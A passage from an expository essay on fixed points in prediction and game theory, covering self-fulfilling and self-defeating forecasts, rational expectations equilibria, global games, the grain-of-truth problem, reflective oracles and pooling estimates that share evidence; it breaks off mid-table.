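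Suppose a radio station announces each morning what share of a road's capacity drivers will use, and every driver believes it. If the forecast is below one half, everyone takes the road and fills it. Otherwise, everyone stays away. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, however much the station knows about the drivers. For example, a forecast of 0.3 leads to a full road, and a forecast of 0.8 leads to an empty one.

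If drivers instead react gradually, so that a forecast of x leads them to use a share 1 − x of the road, a forecast of 0.3 is still wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 is right.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a forecaster can be right in public about people who react to the forecast. Suppose farmers grow more when they expect a high price, and the extra supply lowers the price:

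actual price = 12 − ½ × the price farmers expect

Without a forecast, farmers expect a price of 6 and it turns out to be 9. If a forecaster publishes 9 and the farmers believe it, the price will be 7.5. But if the forecaster publishes 8, the price will be 8.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and stays within limits. The economist Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls in 1954. Publishing a poll can attract voters to the leader or to the underdog, but some published figure will still match the result if the vote varies continuously with that figure.

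Finding the right figure is harder, because the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the farmers move their expected price only halfway from 6 to the published price, the correct forecast is 8.4 instead of 8. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If all the depositors believe the forecaster, he or she can make either "most will withdraw" or "few will withdraw" come true, even if nobody could have made a reliable private prediction.

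Philosophers were still arguing about Simon's proof decades later, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) tried to refute it. One objection from that time was that the proof treats votes as continuous, although they come in whole numbers. This makes little practical difference in a large group. For example, if 101 drivers see a forecast that n cars will use a road, and 101 − n of them then take it, no whole-number forecast is exactly right, but a forecast of 50 is off by only one car.

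Rewarding accuracy doesn't always produce the correct forecast. Suppose the chance that a bank fails is 0.2 plus half the published probability, so 0.4 is correct. The forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast, p, and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty works out at

0.2 + 0.1p

The expected squared error is 0.24 for the correct forecast but only 0.20 for a forecast of 0, which is wrong because the bank would still fail 20% of the time. Announcing 0 makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected error by more than the wrong forecast raises it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies this problem for an "oracle AI", a system whose predictions can influence the world. One remedy, named in the title, is to train the system as if its forecast had no effect on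 the outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and repeatedly changes the forecast to the chance of failure it produced would move to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards the correct forecast of 0.4.

### What guarantees a fixed point

Both 1954 proofs use L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, a continuous rule has at least one fixed point if it takes every point of a closed, bounded and convex set to a point in the same set. For example, suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point in that range. If any one of the theorem's conditions fails, there may be no fixed point.

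| Condition | Example that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is continuous | The road is full if the forecast is below one half and empty otherwise | The outcome jumps past the forecast |
| The set is bounded | Each of two rivals bids 1 more than the other | The bids rise without limit |
| The set is closed, so it includes its edges | Ann must choose a number below 1 and always moves halfway to 1 | The only candidate is 1, which she can't choose |
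| The set is convex, so it includes everything between any two of its points | A lone driver can only drive or stay at home, and does the opposite of the forecast | The answer would lie between the two choices |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An upward jump, for example, does not prevent a consistent estimate from existing. If everyone withdraws their money when the forecast is at least one half, and nobody withdraws when it is lower, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both right.

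In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow several answers, as when Ann has several equally good choices. The set of answers at each point must be convex, and if a series of points approaches a limit while acceptable answers at those points approach a limit too, the limiting answer must be acceptable at the limiting point. If drivers are indifferent when the forecast is exactly one half, any share of them may drive at that forecast. If each tosses a coin, about half will drive, as forecast. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomise. For Holmes and Moriarty, if all that matters is whether they meet, the equilibrium is for each to choose his station by tossing a coin.

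The forecaster can also vary the forecast, which makes it right only on average. If the station announces 0.49 on half the days and 0.51 on the others, the road is full after 0.49 and empty after 0.51, so the forecast is wrong every day. But the forecasts average 0.5, and the road is full half the time. Forecasts that match average outcomes in this way are called calibrated. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) study players who respond to public forecasts of each other's actions. The algorithm that makes these forecasts needs only the weaker kind of calibration, which counts nearby forecasts together. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, and the long-run frequencies of play approach a mixture of equilibria.

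Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems don't determine how many fixed points there are or how to reach one. If drivers respond to a forecast x with 1 − x and the station keeps replacing its forecast with the last outcome, a forecast that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If drivers react half as strongly, with 1 − x/2, the forecasts go 0.3, 0.85, 0.575, 0.713, 0.644 and converge to two thirds, because each step halves the distance between any two forecasts.

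A contraction is a rule that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed proportion. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. The set must include its edges but can be unbounded. The matching game is a contraction whenever the coordination weight is below 1. Shrinking every distance isn't enough without a fixed minimum proportion. For example, the rule "x becomes x + 1/x" brings any two numbers above 1 closer together, but it has no fixed point and its results keep rising.

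### Prices that can neither reveal nor hide

Responses can also jump when people learn from prices. If a price differs even slightly between good times and bad, a trader who knows this can use the price to tell good times from bad. If the two prices are equal, the trader learns nothing from the price. In a rational expectations equilibrium, supply equals demand after everyone has used what they can learn from prices. The economist David Kreps showed in 1977 that such an equilibrium may not exist, and Zame (2006), in *Information and Markets*, gives an example with simple numbers.

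In this retelling, Ann and Ben each own one bottle of lemonade and one flask of tea. The day will be hot or cold with equal probability, and only Ann knows which. On a hot day, Ann wants to spend two thirds of her wealth on lemonade and Ben wants to spend one third. On a cold day, these fractions are swapped. If Ben doesn't know the weather, he wants to spend half of his wealth on lemonade. We can choose units so that a bottle and a flask together cost 1. Each person's wealth is then 1, and since there are two bottles, the price of lemonade is half of what they spend on it in total.

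| What Ben knows | Price of lemonade, hot day | Price, cold day | What the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | 1/2 | 1/2 | Nothing |
| Nothing | 7/12 | 5/12 | The weather |

If Ben can infer the weather from the price, his demand and Ann's balance out and the price is the same on both days, so he can't infer the weather from it. But if he can't infer the weather, Ann's demand makes the price differ between the days, which lets him infer it. Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005), in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, likewise describe Kreps's original example as having neither an equilibrium that reveals everything nor one that reveals nothing.

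Roy Radner replied in 1979 that such cases are exceptional. Problems like Kreps's depend on an exact coincidence, which almost any small change removes. For example, suppose Ann wants to spend 70% on lemonade on a hot day instead of two thirds. If Ben knows the weather, the price is now 0.517 on hot days and 0.5 on cold ones, so he can learn the weather from the price, and the equilibrium exists. Radner proved that when there are finitely many possible signals, almost every economy has an equilibrium whose prices reveal all of them.

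This reply is convincing when there are finitely many signals and prices are exact, but it can fail if either condition is dropped. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), a survey, reports that the general existence results require extra assumptions about dimensions, roughly because a single price can't be relied on to reveal several separate quantities. Rounding can also bring the problem back. If Ben sees prices only to the nearest tenth, he can't distinguish 0.517 from 0.5. He then spends half his wealth on lemonade, which moves the prices to 0.6 and about 0.42, so he can now tell them apart.

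Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a forecaster who publishes predictions based on rich data that traders can learn from.

Some supposed cases of non-existence turn out to be mistakes in the analysis. Rondina and Walker (2011) re-examined a well-known case in which traders learn from prices over time, in *A Note on Futia (1981)’s Non-Existence Pathology of Rational Expectations Equilibria*. They found that an equilibrium exists once traders take the structure of the model into account, and that it is the same as if the traders shared all their information.

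Prices can reveal information only if somebody collects it first. If collecting it is costly and the price reveals all of it, nobody will pay to collect it. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and paying may be worthwhile again. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz avoided this circularity by adding traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, so prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Zame shows that when both the cost of information and this random trading are tiny, the share of traders who buy information depends on which vanishes first. The share falls to 0 if the random trading does, and rises to 1 if the cost does.

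Glycopantis and colleagues recommend replacing rational expectations equilibrium with the private core. It consists of contracts in which what each person receives depends only on what that person privately knows, and which no group could improve on with similar contracts among its members. Kreps's economy has a private core. But the private core describes what people could agree to, so it doesn't settle what Ben should conclude from a market price.

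### Games with infinitely many states

Harsanyi proved that a game of private information always has an equilibrium if the numbers of players, actions and states of the world are finite. Robert Simon used a three-player game in 2003 to show that this can fail when there is a continuum of states. His game still had approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing their action. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, constructed a game with two players and two actions that has no approximate equilibria either.

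Hellman's game works like an endless chain of choices between "up" and "down", with the two players choosing at alternate positions. A random plus or minus sign determines how each choice's payoff depends on the next choice in the chain.

| Sign | Choice | Payoff if the next choice is up | Payoff if the next choice is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | Up | 1 | 0 |
| Plus | Down | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Minus | Up | 0.7 | 0.7 |
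| Minus | Down | 1 | 0 |

A player does best to match the next choice after a plus and to do the opposite after a minus. The chain has no end to work backwards from, but we can make one choice arbitrarily and fill in the others to fit, so every individual chain has a solution. But there are uncountably many chains, and no way of solving them all gives a measurable strategy, meaning one regular enough to have well-defined probabilities and average payoffs. Hellman requires strategies to be measurable because otherwise a player can't calculate an expected value from them.

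The assumption of finitely many states is therefore the one that fails, but a game with a continuum of states can still have an equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber proved in 1985 that one exists if there are finitely many actions and the players' private information has a joint probability density with respect to independent signals. The auction in which Ann's and Ben's numbers each lie between 0 and 1 meets this density condition. Hellman's game doesn't, because what one player sees is too closely tied to what the other sees.

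Unlike Kreps's example, Hellman's still works after small changes to the payoffs and probabilities. The published version, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), also uses the example to build another game with no equilibrium, even in non-measurable strategies. Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria*, constructed a three-player game without measurable approximate equilibria. Levy (2020), in *On games without approximate equilibria*, points out that their result also settles a question about ordinary games, by showing that a game can lack even an approximate equilibrium when its payoffs are bounded and are continuous in each player's choice taken separately.

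These games are artificial, but Hellman's warning matters in practice because modellers often replace a large finite number of states with a continuum to simplify the algebra. They can't assume that the continuum model has an equilibrium just because the original did.

### Two funders and two answers

A more common difficulty is having too many fixed points. Suppose Ann and Ben each gain θ if both fund a project. Someone who funds it alone gets θ − 1, and someone who doesn't fund it gets 0. If p is the chance that Ben funds it, Ann's valuation of funding is

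θ − (1 − p)

When θ is below 0, nobody should fund, and when it is above 1, everybody should. In between, "both fund" and "neither funds" are both fixed points. If θ is 0.4, Ann should fund only if she thinks the probability that Ben will fund is above 0.6. A first guess of 0.7 therefore leads her to "both fund", while a guess of 0.5 leads her to "neither funds". There is also a third fixed point, at which each funds with probability 0.6 and both are indifferent, but step-by-step reasoning finds it only if the first guess is exactly 0.6.

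Both funders prefer that they both fund, but that doesn't guarantee they will. Without more evidence, Ann knows only that funding is worth between −0.6 and 0.4 to her.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty about θ can leave only one answer. Suppose Ann and Ben know nothing about θ at first, and each then sees it with a small independent error. If Ann sees a number below 0, she won't fund whatever Ben does. If she sees exactly 0, there is a 50% chance that Ben saw something lower and won't fund, so she expects to lose at least half a unit. She therefore refuses at 0 and also at slightly higher numbers. Ben reasons in the same way, so Ann has to allow for his refusing at those numbers too, and the range in which both refuse keeps growing. The same argument works downwards from 1, where both are sure to fund. With normally distributed errors that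 have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first steps are:

| Step | Both refuse below | Both fund above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The two limits meet at 0.5. Someone who sees exactly the threshold number thinks the other person is equally likely to fund or refuse, so funding is worth θ − ½, which is zero only when θ is 0.5. The size of the error doesn't affect this threshold. Carlsson and van Damme called such problems global games because players have to consider a range of possible games. In 1998, Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency crises, in which many traders decide whether to attack a currency.

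The unique answer can be a bad one. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both refuse and each gives up a gain of 0.4. As in the email game, the argument works only if extreme cases are possible, here values of θ below 0 and above 1. It also depends on the kind of doubt people have. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that other, equally small doubts could make funding the only answer when θ is 0.4.

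### When public information brings the problem back

A further objection is that people usually share some evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben both see a public signal, y, with precision α, as well as private signals with precision β. Morris and Shin worked out that funding whenever one's estimate of θ is above k is an equilibrium if

k = F(√g × (k − y)), where g = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β))

Here F(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The left-hand side is the expected value of θ for someone at the threshold, and the right-hand side is the chance that the other person's estimate is lower. As in the matching game, Ann expects Ben's estimate to be closer to the public signal than hers is. If g is at most 2π (about 6.3), the equation has only one solution for every y. If g is larger, some public signals allow several thresholds.

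If the public signal is 0.5 and all the signals have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, g is about 67. There are then three possible thresholds, very close to 0, 0.5 and 1, so Ann faces almost the same problem as at the start. If the public error is 0.2, a private error below about 0.13 guarantees a single threshold. Halving the public error to 0.1 lowers that limit to about 0.034. Private evidence therefore has to improve much faster than public evidence to keep the guarantee.

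George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that when people see a market price that reflects everyone's private evidence, more precise private evidence also makes the price more informative. Several equilibria can therefore remain however precise the private evidence becomes.

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in an experiment published in 2004. Groups of fifteen people repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky one. The risky option paid Y, but only if enough of the group chose it, and the number needed was lower when Y was higher. In some sessions everyone knew Y exactly, so there could be several equilibria. In others, each person saw only a private approximation of Y, and the theory predicted a single threshold.

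In both kinds of session, people tended to choose the risky option when its value was above some threshold, and outcomes were about equally predictable. The thresholds were closer to the theory's prediction with private information. When everyone knew Y, people took the risk at somewhat lower values, which moved them towards the best outcome for the group. Changes in the payoffs mostly shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts.

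This supports using the global-games threshold as a rough forecast of what people will do, even when they share the same information. It gives less support to the theory's explanation, because public information didn't make outcomes noticeably harder to predict. People may be unsure what others will do even when they are sure of the payoffs. If Ann has no record of how similar funders behaved, a threshold of 0.5 is a reasonable first guess. If she knows that everyone has seen the same good report, she should expect them to fund at somewhat lower values.

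### Recognising each kind of trouble

An estimator who recalculates valuations step by step can often tell what is wrong from the way they behave.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates alternate between the same values | People overreact, or their response jumps | Average each new estimate with the previous one |
| Estimates keep growing | Feedback is too strong | Look for a missing limit, and don't use the algebraic solution |
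| Different starting guesses give different answers | There are several fixed points | Estimate the probability of each from past behaviour |
| Assuming that a price reveals something makes it reveal nothing, and the reverse | The problem resembles Kreps's economy | Change the numbers slightly, and check how precisely people see prices |
| The answer keeps changing as the model includes more states | The continuous version may have no equilibrium | Use only as many states as people can tell apart |
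| The answer depends on which small quantity is ignored first | The limit is not well defined | Use realistic sizes for both quantities |

Averaging helps to separate the two causes of alternating estimates. With the gradual drivers, a forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7, and the two average to 0.5, the fixed point. With the drivers who all switch at one half, the averaged forecasts end up alternating between one third and two thirds. Smaller steps would bring these forecasts closer to one half, but the road would still be either full or empty.

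To check for more than one fixed point, Ann can calculate once from the lowest possible guess and once from the highest. If higher guesses never lead to lower answers, as with the two funders, every fixed point lies between the two results, so if the results are the same, there is only one fixed point. When θ is 0.4, the results are "neither funds" and "both fund", so the answer is still undetermined.

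## Predicting agents as complex as oneself

Recalculating valuations step by step works only if Ann can tell how Ben would respond to each one. This is hard when Ben is as good at predicting as she is, because his response depends on what he predicts about her. There may be a fixed point that neither of them can calculate or learn from experience.

Matching pennies is a simple game with this problem. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads half the time, so a round is worth ½ to each of them. Now suppose Ann and Ben are computer programs that make no random choices and can read each other's code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain in *Reflective Oracles* why the programs can't both predict each other. If each tries to run the other's code, neither ever finishes. And as with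 Holmes and Moriarty, no pair of definite choices is a fixed point.

### Learning from repeated play

Ann might instead learn to predict Ben by playing many rounds. Suppose he always shows heads. Ann starts out 99% sure that he tosses a fair coin each time, and gives "always heads" a 1% chance. After ten heads in a row, she gives "always heads" a probability of 91%, and after twenty, 99.99%.

Ann can't learn a strategy that she has ruled out. If Ben strictly alternates between heads and tails, but Ann assumes he is flipping a coin with some fixed bias, she will still give heads a 50% chance after a thousand alternations. Her prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some weight, however small, to Ben's actual strategy.

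In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if everyone's prior meets this condition, people who repeat a game forever will, with probability 1, eventually play almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem assumes that players see all past actions, know their own payoffs, and follow the best strategy given their beliefs, which treat the other players' strategies as independent. They don't need to know each other's payoffs.

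The difficulty is choosing the priors. Ben's strategy is his best reply to his beliefs about Ann, so her prior has to give weight to that reply, and his prior has to give weight to her best reply to her beliefs about him. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other agent uses.

Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. Suppose Ann and Ben play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever Ann believes about Ben's chosen round, her best reply is another strategy of this kind. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016),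 in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this fails if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They remark that a Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than whatever she is predicting, a condition that Ann and Ben can't both meet when predicting each other.

### Two obstacles in matching pennies

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in games like matching pennies, no set of strategies has all of these properties, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) list in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*:

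| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions |
| Caution and symmetry | The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails |
| Purity | For any randomised strategy, the set contains a definite strategy that only makes choices the randomised one is reasonably likely to make |
| Consistency | Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set |

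The conflict is easiest to see when both players use deterministic strategies. If both learn to predict each other and respond well, Ann matches Ben's coin almost every time and Ben avoids matching hers almost every time. These outcomes can't both happen. Randomising would avoid this, but the purity condition requires any set containing randomised strategies to contain deterministic ones too.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. Suppose a small random change makes a win with heads worth 1.003 to Ann instead of 1. She is then indifferent only if she thinks Ben will show heads with probability 1/2.003, or about 49.93%. If the changes to the payoffs come from a continuous range, the chance of a tie is zero, so neither player randomises. Then either they fail to predict each other,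 or one of them fails to exploit the other's predictable choices.

Neither result contradicts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but both suggest that its main condition rarely holds.

### A belief that does not fit

In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published a paradox that rules out the most ambitious version of one apparent solution to Ann's problem, which is to leave nothing out of her prior. It resembles Bertrand Russell's question of whether the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself, where either answer implies the opposite.

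In the belief version, Ann believes that Ben assumes that Ann believes that Ben's assumption is wrong. An assumption here is a person's strongest belief, which implies all their other beliefs on the subject. Ben's assumption about Ann is like a list of exactly the types of Ann he thinks are possible, where a type is again a label for everything she privately believes.

One of Ann's types is sceptical if, as that type, she is certain that Ben's list leaves her type out. Suppose that Ben's list contains exactly the sceptical types, and that Ann is certain of this. Her own type can't be sceptical, because she would then be certain that the list includes it. But if it isn't sceptical, she is certain that the list leaves it out, which makes it sceptical after all, so the assumptions contradict each other.

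- If it is, it belongs on Ben's list. Ann is certain of what the list contains, so she is certain that her type is on it. Her type is therefore not sceptical.
- If it isn't, Ben's list leaves it out. Ann is certain of this too, so her type is sceptical.

Either answer leads to a contradiction, so no model can contain both Ben's assumption and Ann's certainty about it. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that every model of two people's beliefs leaves out some assumption that the people could describe in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Ann therefore can't have a prior that covers every assumption Ben could describe. The universal type space described earlier avoids the paradox because it contains only beliefs that meet certain mathematical conditions.

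### An oracle that predicts its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues let programs predict each other by allowing some questions to have random answers. The programs consult a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, and a reflective one can predict both ordinary programs and programs that consult it. Ann and Ben need a reflective oracle because each would be using the oracle to predict the other.

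Each question specifies a program and a probability p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, it can give either answer or choose at random.

The oracle sometimes needs to answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use an extension of Kakutani's theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

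In matching pennies, let a be the probability that Ann shows heads and b the probability that Ben does. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b. She sets up a small program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of heads − value of tails + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. She shows heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". For Ann, the formula simplifies to b. Ben uses the same method, but heads is worth 1 − a to him and tails is worth a, so his formula simplifies to 1 − a.

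| If b is | Ann's answer | So a is | Ben's answer | So b is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above ½ | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |
| below ½ | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |

Both rows lead to contradictions, so b must be ½. The same reasoning gives ½ for a. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program tosses a coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs that choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the programs to play it.

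### A large set with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for the set of all strategies that a program can follow with the help of one particular oracle. This set includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow. If a program might run forever without choosing an action, the oracle fills in the missing probability.

Ann's prior gives some weight to each of these strategies. Her prediction is a weighted average of what they would do. A program with the oracle can calculate this prediction and find her best reply, using the oracle to compare what each action is worth. Ann's own strategy is therefore in the set, so Ben's prior gives it some weight too.

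No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate the answers of at least one reflective oracle. The program builds a table of answers to the first k questions and checks that they are consistent with the results of running the programs in those questions for k steps. It then adds another question and increases the precision, backtracking whenever it can't extend the table. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the program can't compute how close they are. This property, called limit-computability, makes approximation possible in principle but doesn't make it practical.

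The solution avoids Nachbar's result because some randomised strategies in the set have no deterministic counterpart in it, so the set lacks the purity property. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can change by any real number, and programs can describe only a countable number of games. The oracle can also adjust Ann's and Ben's beliefs so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same.

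When people don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth in their priors, meaning some weight on the truth, is not always enough for them to learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Ben always shows heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. Ben could win every round by showing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each believes that any change of habit would very probably mean never winning again, so neither tries anything else or collects the evidence that would show the truth.

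Thompson sampling solves this problem by making people explore. Ann picks one hypothesis at random, using her current beliefs as the probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. She then updates her beliefs and picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each person is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. This holds only in situations that come up, since nobody learns how others would behave in those that don't.

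### What the newer work relaxes

According to Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not state or prove its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They supply a proof and drop the earlier paper's requirement that all players know the others are Bayesian, since it is enough for each player's prior to cover the strategies in the set. With Thompson sampling, the players don't need to know at first that anyone else exists.

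*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that Ann's choice tells her nothing about Ben's. Its agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability q that Ben will make the same choice as her in the prisoner's dilemma. Her expected value is then 2q if she cooperates and q + 3(1 − q) if she defects, so she should cooperate if q is above ¾.

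This calculation is wrong under standard game theory, because Ann's choice doesn't cause Ben's and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he does. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that resemble each other, such as copies of one AI model. They prove that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to others'. Meulemans and colleagues still use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth.

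### Everyone has to use the same oracle

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, has worked on an alternative to reflective oracles. It responds to the objection that choosing an oracle means arbitrarily picking one fixed point from an enormous number, and that all the agents have to pick the same one. For example, the two funders each gain 0.4 if both fund a project, but a lone funder loses 0.6. One oracle leads both to fund it, and another leads neither to. If Ann uses the first oracle and Ben uses the second, Ann funds the project alone and loses 0.6.

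Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that everyone shares an oracle. They suggest it may be more reasonable for people who share a culture, or for parts of a single mind. The objection seems right to me, because oracles show that agents can have consistent beliefs about each other but don't explain how strangers would arrive at the same beliefs.

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets Ann use hypotheses that describe only part of Ben's behaviour. For example, she might hypothesize that he cooperates whenever she cooperated in the previous round, and assume nothing about his other moves. She values each hypothesis by the payoff she can guarantee if it is true. She can therefore learn something useful about Ben even if her prior leaves out his full strategy.

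In one proposed method for repeated games, Ann has a finite list of hypotheses about Ben. She acts on one that would guarantee her a high payoff until Ben does something it rules out, and then tries another. The list includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, which no action of Ben's can rule out. If any hypothesis on the list is true and Ann is patient enough, her average payoff will be at least what that hypothesis guarantees. This result holds only if her experiments do no permanent damage, so it fails if Ben responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

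In the prisoner's dilemma, both players might start by defecting, hoping to get 3 per round. When this fails, they lower their demands, and if they do so at similar speeds, they may end up cooperating for 2 each. If Ann gives up her ambitious hypotheses much faster than Ben, she may get only 1. Kosoy conjectures that two players either end up close to a Pareto optimal outcome, or one gets only what they could have guaranteed alone while the other plays a best reply.

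The argument for this is still informal, and it covers only hypotheses without probabilities. If Ben chooses his moves in matching pennies by tossing a coin, they will eventually contradict any hypothesis that keeps restricting them. Ann is left with the hypothesis that anything may happen, which guarantees her nothing if she doesn't randomize. Tossing a coin herself would give her an expected ½ per round.

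### Agents built in levels

Another proposal is to build agents in levels, so that each reasons about the levels below. A level-0 agent simply takes an action. A level-1 agent plays the best reply to the action it expects. A level-2 agent also considers how its own choice will affect a level-1 agent's reply. If two drivers are heading straight for each other, a level-2 driver keeps going because a level-1 driver will foresee this and swerve.

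An agent one level above its opponent can do very well. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Ann is at level 3 and commits to cooperating with 51% of whatever probability Ben chooses. If Ben, at level 2, cooperates with probability q, his expected payoff is

1 + 2 × 0.51q − q = 1 + 0.02q

He therefore does best to cooperate every time, which gives him 1.02 and Ann 2.49.

As in level-k models of human reasoning, this depends on the other player being at a lower level. When two agents are at the same level, the regress returns. Each agent is a rule that turns beliefs about the other's lower-level behaviour into lower-level behaviour of its own. For both to have correct beliefs, their behaviours must be replies to each other, which makes the pair a fixed point. They then repeat this at each lower level until they reach actions.

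For two level-1 agents in matching pennies, the fixed point is again ½ for each. But if Ann always shows heads when she is indifferent, there is no fixed point. Other games may have several fixed points, and the proposal then values the game by the worst of them, which gives only a lower limit. Agents at higher levels also have to calculate fixed points to work out what their options are worth. It isn't clear that they can do this without the jumps that stop a fixed point from existing, and they may need a reflective oracle after all.

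## Combining several estimates of one quantity

A group that has to act together often needs a single estimate. Averaging is the obvious method, and Palley (2016) notes in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* that it works best when everyone's evidence is separate and equally good. But people often rely on some of the same evidence, and many have already adjusted their estimates after hearing each other's, so an average counts some evidence several times.

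### Recovering the evidence behind two estimates

Suppose three equally precise studies have measured what a project is worth, and before them every value seemed equally likely (a flat prior). Ann and Ben have both read the first study, which found 0. Each has also read one study that the other hasn't seen, and both of these found 12. Ann averages 0 and 12 and estimates 6, and Ben does the same. The average of their estimates is 6 too, but the three studies together support

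(0 + 12 + 12) / 3 = 8

No weighted average of 6 and 6 can equal 8. Ann and Ben each give the shared study half the weight, but it should get only a third.

If Ben tells Ann his estimate, she can correct hers. She knows that the shared study found 0, so his other study must have found 12. Cat, who has to make the decision and has read none of the studies, can't do this, because Ann and Ben would also both have said 6 if all three studies had found 6.

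Cat can tell these cases apart by asking each of them to predict what the other will say. Ann thinks the project is worth 6, so she expects Ben's private study to have found about 6. She therefore expects him to average 0 and 6 and say 3. Ben makes the same prediction about her. If s is the shared result and t is a private one, Cat has two equations for each person:

estimate: ½s + ½t = 6

prediction: ½s + ½ × 6 = 3

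The second gives s = 0, and the first then gives t = 12. Cat can now average one 0 and two 12s to get 8. If all three studies had found 6, the predictions would have been 6 and so would her answer.

To write these equations, Cat has to know how precise the private studies are compared with the shared one. Let w be the private study's share of one person's total precision, which is one half here. The general equations are

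estimate = (1 − w)s + wt

prediction = (1 − w)s + w × estimate

She then weights each result by its precision. The table shows what she would conclude from estimates of 6 and predictions of 3 if she assumed different values of w.

| Assumed w | Shared result | Private results | Pooled estimate, two people | Pooled estimate, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 15 | 8.25 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
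| 2/3 | −3 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

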